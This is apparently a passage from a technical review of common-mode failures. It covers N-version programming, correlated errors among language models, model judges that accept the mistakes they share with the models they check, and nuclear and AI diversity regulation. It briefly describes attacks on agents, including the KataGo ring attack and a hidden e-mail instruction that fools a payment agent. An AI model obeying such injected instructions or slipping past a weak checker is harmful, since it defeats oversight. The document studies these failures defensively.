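| Entropy bonus | One policy's actions | A minimum reward under limited changes to rewards or, more weakly, dynamics | Little extra computation, but some loss of precision | Random movement along a single route, and use of bad actions |
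| KL regularisation | One policy's actions, through the choice of reference | With a moving reference, convergence to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games | A reference policy and careful tuning | Mode collapse, or harm from an overconfident reference |
| Repertoire of solutions | Ways of doing the same task | For SMERL, a good policy for a defined set of changes, given enough behaviours | Training many behaviours and testing them after a change | No stored behaviour works, or trials are unsafe |
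| One adversary | Disturbances or attacks | Best worst-case score at a Nash equilibrium | Training a second policy | A new adversary finds another weakness |
| Population of opponents | Opponents | For PSRO, convergence in finite two-player zero-sum games with exact best responses | Training many policies | Slow progress, similar opponents, or too little training for each |

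## Whether separately built agents fail independently

A designer can run several separately built systems instead of making one agent more robust, so that if one fails, another can take over or the others can outvote it. This helps only if the systems fail on different inputs. A common-mode failure occurs when several systems fail on the same input or from the same cause.

### Why hard inputs cause joint failures

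Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. If two programs each failed on 1% of inputs and their failures were independent, both would fail on only 0.01% of inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why this calculation is usually too optimistic.

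Let *θ*(*x*) be the proportion of all the programs teams might write that would fail on input *x*, which measures the input's difficulty. Two teams working separately each produce a program that fails on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*), so both fail on it with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(one given program fails) = E[*θ*]

P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

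If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be just the first term, (E[*θ*])². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate. One program's failure is a sign that the input is hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

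Suppose *θ* is 0.001 for 99% of inputs and 0.5 for the other 1%. Then

E[*θ*] = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599

E[*θ*²] = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.00250.

Each of the two systems fails on about 0.6% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0036% of inputs, but both actually fail on 0.25%, about 70 times as many. When one system fails, the other fails on the same input 42% of the time.

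Adding a second system still cuts the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.25% if something can detect the first one's failure and switch over. A majority vote among three systems needs no such detector, but it only lowers the rate to 0.5% because the majority is wrong on half of the hard inputs. If *θ* were 0.6 on those inputs, voting would raise the failure rate on them to 65%, and adding more systems would push it towards 100%.

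Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Five programs voting together fail about a hundredth as often as one, but they would fail less than a hundred-thousandth as often if their failures were independent. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but it takes 17 in this example.

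These figures assume that inputs arrive at random. An attacker who has found the hard inputs in the first example can send those alone, and both systems then fail 25% of the time. The ring attack on KataGo, for instance, also won some games against a Go program with a different kind of network.

### Methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller extended this model to teams that deliberately use different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. An input may then have difficulty *θ*ₐ for one method and *θ*ᵦ for the other, so that

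P(both fail) = E[*θ*ₐ*θ*ᵦ] = E[*θ*ₐ] E[*θ*ᵦ] + Cov(*θ*ₐ, *θ*ᵦ).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, which makes joint failures rarer than they would be if the methods failed independently. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* by generalising a model of redundant hardware.

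In the example above, suppose each method still has 1% of inputs with a difficulty of 0.5, but the 1% differs between methods. Each system fails as often as before, but both fail on only 0.0011% of inputs, less than a third of the rate expected if their failures were independent. The designer needs to find methods whose weaknesses differ.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of independence is an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 and later defended in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

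The programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and six never failed. But their failures coincided so often that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Groups of three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, far less often than a single program. If failures had been independent, that average would have been at most about 0.00015%.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed a casual development process, objecting that the programs were class projects with a short specification, no common standards and too little testing. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990) describes a stricter process with rules for isolating the teams and requirements for diversity. Avizienis's group had run its own experiment with six programs in six languages and found only one pair of identical faults among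 the 82 removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the earlier experiments by Avizienis's group for which failure rates were available. They had isolated the programmers in the same way, and every correlated failure involved programs from both universities. The six-language experiment counted identical faults but did not test whether programs failed on the same input, which quite different faults can also cause. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left less room for diversity.

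A later NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. This supports Knight and Leveson's result more strongly than the argument over methods does, although they claimed only that independence failed for their particular problem. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* also examines 20 programs written to do the same job, but its results are more encouraging. Fewer than 12% of the 61 faults were correlated, and proper testing easily detected most of these. The two that were hard to detect both came from ambiguities in the specification.

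### The same task for AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students. They combined five coding agents, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 candidate programs, of which 48 passed the same kind of acceptance test. Of those 48, 27 never failed on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

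In 210 pairs, both programs failed at least once. In 121 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121, they came from different coding agents. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them if they lie almost in a line. Rewriting the program in another language does not correct this mistake.

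Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, though the worst group failed on 419 inputs. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single programs' failures. Without it, their average would have been about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program.

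### How often language models make the same mistake

Separately built language models share more than a specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that their developers train them on overlapping public data, sometimes start from the same base models and evaluate them with the same tests.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one set of questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another set, with more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

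Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they had none of these things in common. On the first set of questions, the researchers' statistical model predicts 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different developers. This rises to 62% if they share a developer, or to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

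Better models do not necessarily fail together more often overall, because they make fewer mistakes. Some of the agreement also comes from faulty tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models sometimes agreed on a "wrong" answer because the question was flawed.

### Why a large panel may add little

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. With *k* judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of *φ*, the effective number is

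*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*].

Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391 when judging how pairs of sentences were related, so together they were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

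The table compares majority votes with the best single model on Kohli's three tests and on the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

| Test | Number of models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations, MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence relations, SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Likely explanations, AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
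| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

A panel can still beat its average member, which helps if the designer doesn't know in advance which model will be best. On MNLI, the average judge scored 67.5%. In these tests, Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. Those people often disagreed, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings.

At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the legal questions, but a vote cannot identify which one to trust. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that a method that selects one of the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − *β* of questions, where *β* is the share that every model gets wrong. All 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%).

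Correlations between pairs of models do not determine *β*. Suppose three models take a test of four questions, each gets two wrong, and each pair has one error in common. All three might fail the same question, and each might fail one of the others alone, which makes *β* 25%. Or each pair might fail a different question together, with all three never failing the same one, which makes *β* 0. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases. In Chen's data, a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted a *β* of only 2.3%, less than half the observed figure.

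Choosing models for their diversity has produced only small gains so far. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used the Vendi Score to select the most diverse groups of models. Models in these groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than those in groups of similar ability, but the difference was within the margin of error.

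### Algorithmic monoculture

When many organisations rely on the same or similar models, they can all make the same mistake. Researchers call this reliance algorithmic monoculture, and hiring is a common example. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if every employer's model makes the same error.

Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms ranking applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would choose the same quarter.

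Some of this agreement may be justified, since an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere. The researchers also cite an argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who receive several offers have more choice. The case against monoculture is therefore strongest where models make the same errors, and agreement between their decisions does not show how often they do so.

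### Using one model to check another

If a checker tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks, its approval is weak evidence that an answer is right. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same developer, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. The judges also marked down more accurate models for correct answers to questions the judges themselves got wrong.

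Using a checker from another family may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the share of false claims that two models both accept as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each accepts and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Lowering *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the more independent checker accepts 25% of false claims, the figure is 9.5%, and most of the gain is lost. Lowering both models' error rates to 15% would reduce it to 6.8%, even with *ρ* still at 0.36.

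Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used models' internal activity to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the activity another way, pairing across families again lowered the correlation, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A checker's accuracy can therefore matter more than whether it comes from a different family.

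The evidence for using a second model is stronger when the task is to find as many problems as possible. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), separate reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models. Differences in how many problems each model reported could explain some of this gap, and a finding that only one model reports may be a false alarm.

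A designer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models in a pair a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The test misses shared errors where both models accept only the false claim.

How often a builder and its checker fail together is better evidence of their independence than whether different companies built them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the correlation between their failures, and measuring it again whenever either model changes. Even then, both models may follow the same faulty specification. If it leaves out a safety requirement, the checker can correctly confirm that the work meets the specification even though the system is unsafe.

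## Whether diversity can be required as a design standard

US law has required some kinds of diversity in nuclear reactors since 1971, fifteen years before Knight and Leveson published their test of whether separately written programs fail independently. These rules are the closest existing model for an AI diversity standard, and they show how hard it is to decide how much diversity is enough.

### What nuclear regulators require

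A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down in an emergency. It usually has several identical channels, so it still works if one fails. But if they all run the same software, a single design error can disable every channel at once.

One US regulation requires two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction. They must be based on different design principles, and one must use control rods. Another, more flexible regulation requires designers of protection systems to use techniques such as functional diversity "to the extent practical". Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review digital systems using its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which is guidance and not itself binding.

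The usual categories of diversity come from Preckshot (1994), in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*.

| Category | What differs | Most effective difference |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The approach to the problem | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital |
| Equipment | The hardware | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs |
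| Function | The physical action taken | Different mechanisms, such as inserting control rods or adding boron |
| Human | The people who build and test the system | Different companies |
| Signal | The quantities measured | Different quantities sensed by different physical effects, such as pressure and neutron flux |
| Software | The programs | Different algorithms, logic and program architecture |

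Preckshot ranks the differences within each category. For software, using another programming language ranks last because modern languages offer much the same features. The later experiment with coding agents supports this ranking, since changing the language did not correct the most common mistake.

To find out where a plant needs diversity, an analyst works through these steps:

1. Divide the control equipment into blocks, which are the smallest parts whose internal failures will not spread to others.
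2. Decide which blocks count as identical and which as diverse, and document the reasons.
3. Assume that a block and all its identical copies fail together, with the most harmful outputs that are credible.
4. Calculate whether the remaining equipment would keep the plant within safety limits. For events that operators expect during the plant's life, the radiation dose must stay below 10% of the legal limit for accidents.

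The analyst only has to work out what would happen if the joint failure occurred, not estimate how likely it is. The NRC considers that likelihood impossible to predict with traditional design analysis.

Under the NRC's 1993 policy, a plant needed a diverse backup whenever a common-mode failure could disable a safety function. The backup could do the same job or a different one that also kept the plant safe. In 2023, the commissioners began allowing applicants to show instead that other measures would prevent or limit the failure, or that the failure adds little risk. If the risk is significant and the other measures are inadequate, the plant still needs a diverse backup.

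An applicant can also rule out a common-mode failure through testing, but only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program's logic. This is practical only for very simple devices. Even a camera with 100 pixels and 256 shades of grey can produce more than 10²⁴⁰ different images, so no agent that relies on a camera could be tested this thoroughly.

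Applicants who rely on diversity within a system must show that each diverse part can perform the safety function alone. The parts must not share power supplies, memory or engineering tools whose failure would disable both. An equivalent rule would be hard to meet with two language models trained on much the same data.

### Putting a number on enough

In Preckshot's method, the final judgement rests on a documented argument, and plant operators found it hard to predict which arguments the NRC would accept. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) therefore tries to establish how much diversity is enough. It recommends three combinations of features, each based on a different choice of technology. The strongest pairs analogue equipment with digital, as at Sizewell in Britain. Another pairs general-purpose processors with programmable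 chips, as at Olkiluoto in Finland, and the third uses two different kinds of processor.

The report also proposes a diversity score. It splits the equipment category in two, which gives seven categories containing 25 possible features. The score is

Σ [category weight × sum of the weights of the features used] / 2.71.

In a category with three features, the weights are ½, ⅓ and ⅙, from the most effective feature to the least. With four features, they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The category weights depend on how often the features in each category appeared in 15 reference designs and official positions. They range from 0.25 for the equipment's manufacturer to 1 for the design. The average total for the 15 references was 2.71. Totals are divided by this number, so the references have an average score of 1, which is also the pass mark.

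In the report's worked example, a reactor protection system uses the top two features for function and signal and the top one for software logic. Its score is

[0.6 × (½ + ⅓) + 0.867 × (½ + ⅓) + 0.733 × 0.4] / 2.71 ≈ 0.56.

The hypothetical operator then adds an analogue backup. When the user selects "different technologies", the accompanying spreadsheet also gives credit for different architectures, manufacturers, processing equipment and design teams, unless the user removes those credits. This selection alone raises the score to at least 1.18.

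The category weights treat frequently used features as effective, but designers may have chosen some because they were cheap. The pass mark is an average, so some reference designs must fall below it unless they all score the same. Most importantly, the calculation uses no data on failures. The NRC now warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that applicants should not rely on it alone.

### Dissimilar redundancy in aircraft

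Aircraft designers use dissimilar redundancy, in which components that do the same job differ in design. The Airbus A320 has two kinds of computer for its pitch and roll controls, with different processors and software. Each of the Boeing 777's three primary flight computers contains three different processors.

US aircraft certification rules do not require diversity. They require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which usually means less than one per billion flight hours, and they do not allow any single failure to cause one. Manufacturers can choose how to meet these targets. DO-178B, the 1992 guidance on aircraft software, treats separately written versions of a program as a supplement to ordinary verification, because the protection they add usually cannot be measured.

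The reference set for the nuclear diversity score leaves out four aircraft and two NASA spacecraft. The stated reasons are that these designs relied on mature development processes instead of diversity, and that limits on size and weight left fewer options. The score therefore cannot show whether a system with little diversity and very careful development is less safe.

Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) reports that an NRC study found that the methods used in aviation, spaceflight and chemical plants are mostly comparable to those used in the nuclear industry. Regulators in these fields seem to differ more in how much they rely on diversity than in the techniques they recognise.

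### What AI law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they must also protect against tampering with training data and against inputs designed to make the model fail.

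Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not require diversity. Two identical copies of a model could count as redundancy, although both would fail on the same input. The article's rule on malicious inputs was probably written for altered images or text, and it is unclear whether the rule covers an opponent that makes an agent fail just by lying on the ground.

Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation cites as the reason for the postponement delays in preparing technical standards, which are meant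 to explain in detail how developers can comply.

The 2026 regulation also moved machinery to the part of Annex I for products governed mainly by sector-specific laws. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as a shift to a sectoral approach. Article 15 will therefore not apply directly to most industrial robots, which are among the agents that domain randomisation and repertoires could help most.

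The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must carry out and document adversarial testing, but the Act does not set a compute budget for the attacker or a pass mark.

Technical standards do not require behavioural diversity. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, including mathematical proofs that a network's output stays stable over a range of inputs. Such a proof establishes consistency rather than variety. ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety, discusses redundancy, ensembles and diversity as possible safety measures, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements.

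The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The 2023 version recommends that organisations evaluate a system's safety, security and resilience and make sure it can fail safely. It recommends diversity only among the people making decisions about AI. NIST also publishes a classification of attacks on machine learning and possible defences.

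None of these documents requires an agent to have more than one way of doing its task, or a set of agents to behave differently from one another.

### Three possible requirements

A regulator who wanted to go further could require developers to use a particular training method, reach a minimum diversity score or pass a specified test. The table compares these options.

| | Named training method | Minimum diversity score | Stated test |
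|---|---|---|---|
| Measurability | Easy to check from training records | Easy to calculate, but dependent on what the score compares | Good, if the rule specifies the test in detail |
| Resistance to gaming | Low | Low | Moderate, if an independent team runs it |
| Link to safety | Indirect | Indirect | Direct, for the failures tested |
| Cost | Depends on the method | Low to measure, sometimes high to achieve | Often high |
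| Transfer across tasks | Poor | Poor | Good for the procedure, but each task needs its own pass mark |

#### A named training method

An inspector could easily check whether a developer had used domain randomisation or an entropy bonus, but would find it harder to tell whether either had made the agent more robust. In Eysenbach and Levine's test, the simulated arm that kept hitting the blocks had an entropy bonus, but its coefficient was too small to matter. A developer could also satisfy a rule on domain randomisation by varying the floor's colour but not its friction.

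More detailed rules might prevent such tricks, but the right settings differ between tasks. On the simulated Half-Cheetah robot, domain randomisation did worse than plain training with one range of friction, but was the most robust method tested with another. A rule could also lock in a method that later becomes outdated. In 2020, a regulator might reasonably have required population training for games with hidden information, but regularised self-play did better in the comparisons published in 2025.

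#### A minimum diversity score

Requiring a diversity score leaves developers free to choose the training method, but the score depends on which features, distances and states the regulator specifies. Developers can also easily increase the score without making a system safer. If the rule required a certain Vendi Score based on foot contact, a developer could meet it by adding robots that stand still and lift different legs.

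Nuclear engineers have also dealt with designs that only appear diverse. Preckshot describes "aspect diversity", in which one relay shuts the reactor down on losing power and another on receiving it. In software, a programmer can imitate this difference with one instruction that reverses a signal. Two suppliers can also sell the same circuit board under different labels.

A score based on joint failures would be more useful. A rule could require that two controllers fail together in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials. If *n* independent trials produce no joint failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that the controllers meet this rule would take about 30,000 trials. Showing fewer than one joint failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years of continuous operation. For such rare failures, regulators have to rely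 partly on arguments about the design.

#### A stated test

A regulator could instead test for the robustness that diversity is supposed to provide. It might test an agent that has no opponent under changed conditions that the developer did not know in advance. For an agent that faces opponents, an independent team could train a new attacker with 10% of the compute used to train the agent. The agent might pass if the attacker won fewer than 5% of games. The developer could meet this standard with varied behaviour, a single robust strategy or any other method.

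However, setting an attacker's budget as a percentage of the defender's training can penalise better defences. In Czempin and Gleave's Laser Tag game, 10% of a self-play agent's 25 million timesteps would give an attacker 2.5 million, probably too few to start winning. Against an agent trained with 80 opponents, the attacker would get about 200 million, four times what had been enough to beat such agents on average. The agent that was harder to exploit would therefore fail the test, while the weaker one would probably pass. A fixed budget, based on how much training a real attacker could do, would avoid this.

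The rule would also have to define what counts towards the budget. In Go, one successful attack on KataGo used 0.7% of the victim's training compute, or 9% if the total includes the older adversary that the attacker started from. Real attackers can reuse published attacks without spending the compute that produced them, so that compute should not count towards the testers' budget.

The rule would also have to specify whether the attacker can read the agent's network, how often it can play against the agent and how much time the agent has to think, since these details could decide the result. To avoid relying on weak attackers, the testers should first show that their method can beat an agent with a known weakness, then report the result for the most successful of several attackers, as *NashDreamer* does.

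The pass mark depends on how the agent will be used. An attack that works 5% of the time may be tolerable in a game. On a payment system, the same attack has a 99.4% chance of working at least once if an attacker can make 100 independent attempts.

Such a test could be expensive. If an agent cost $100 million to train, giving an attacker 10% of that budget could add $10 million, and a major update might require a new test. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) similarly recommends that engineers redo a reactor's safety evaluation if new digital components invalidate earlier assumptions about independence.

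### The case for requiring diversity

The main advantage of a diversity rule is that it can apply before anyone knows how a system will fail. Tests cover only the failures that testers think of or that an attacker finds in time. A backup that works differently may also protect against the failures that tests miss. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity as protection against uncertainty and says engineers use more of it when the uncertainty or the possible harm is greater. Both can be high for AI agents, whose developers often cannot predict how they will behave in a new situation.

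A requirement could also protect people who have no say in which system a company chooses. Suppose ten delivery firms can all use the same controller, which fails on 1% of days, or each use a different one that fails on 1.2%. Every firm has a reason to choose the more reliable controller, but if they all do, all deliveries stop on 1% of days. If they used different controllers that failed independently, there would be slightly more failures in total, but hardly ever a day without deliveries. The public might prefer this for food or medicine.

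The actual benefit would be smaller, because separately built systems often fail together. A standard for individual products would not be enough to secure this benefit, because all ten firms could buy the same controller with the same varied repertoire, and it could fail everywhere at once. To prevent this, a regulator would have to consider the whole market, for instance by limiting how many hospitals in a region rely on one model.

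### The case against

Diversity can do harm when only one action is right. An agent that has a 99% chance of choosing the correct action at each step has only a 37% chance of completing a 100-step procedure without a mistake. An entropy bonus can also make precise tasks, such as flying a quadcopter, harder to learn. A general rule that agents must vary their actions would make some agents less safe.

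Varied behaviour is also harder to check. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, a tester who watches 100 runs has a 90% chance of missing it. An agent with five behaviours has to be safe in each of them and in all 20 possible switches between them. People who work near a robot may also need to predict what it will do next, which is easier if it always behaves the same way.

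A diverse backup can be of poor quality. Preckshot warns that hiring a company with little experience of reactor protection may guarantee both diversity and basic errors that an experienced team would avoid. Developing and maintaining two systems also takes money that the developer could have spent improving one.

These objections apply most strongly to variety within a single policy, which the nuclear rules do not require. Each channel of a protection system should respond to danger in the same way every time, and the diversity comes from another system that works by different means. A designer can pair a predictable main controller with an equally predictable backup. Randomness within a policy is more useful in games such as Stratego.

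The NRC's 2023 policy offers a way to combine testing with diversity. Under a similar policy for AI, developers could first try to show that their agent withstands a stated test, or that its failure would do little harm. If they could show neither, they would have to add a backup that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. For a language-model agent that makes payments, the backup could be a simple program that blocks any transfer above a fixed amount. A hidden instruction in an e-mail might fool the agent, but it would not affect the program, which would not read the e-mail.
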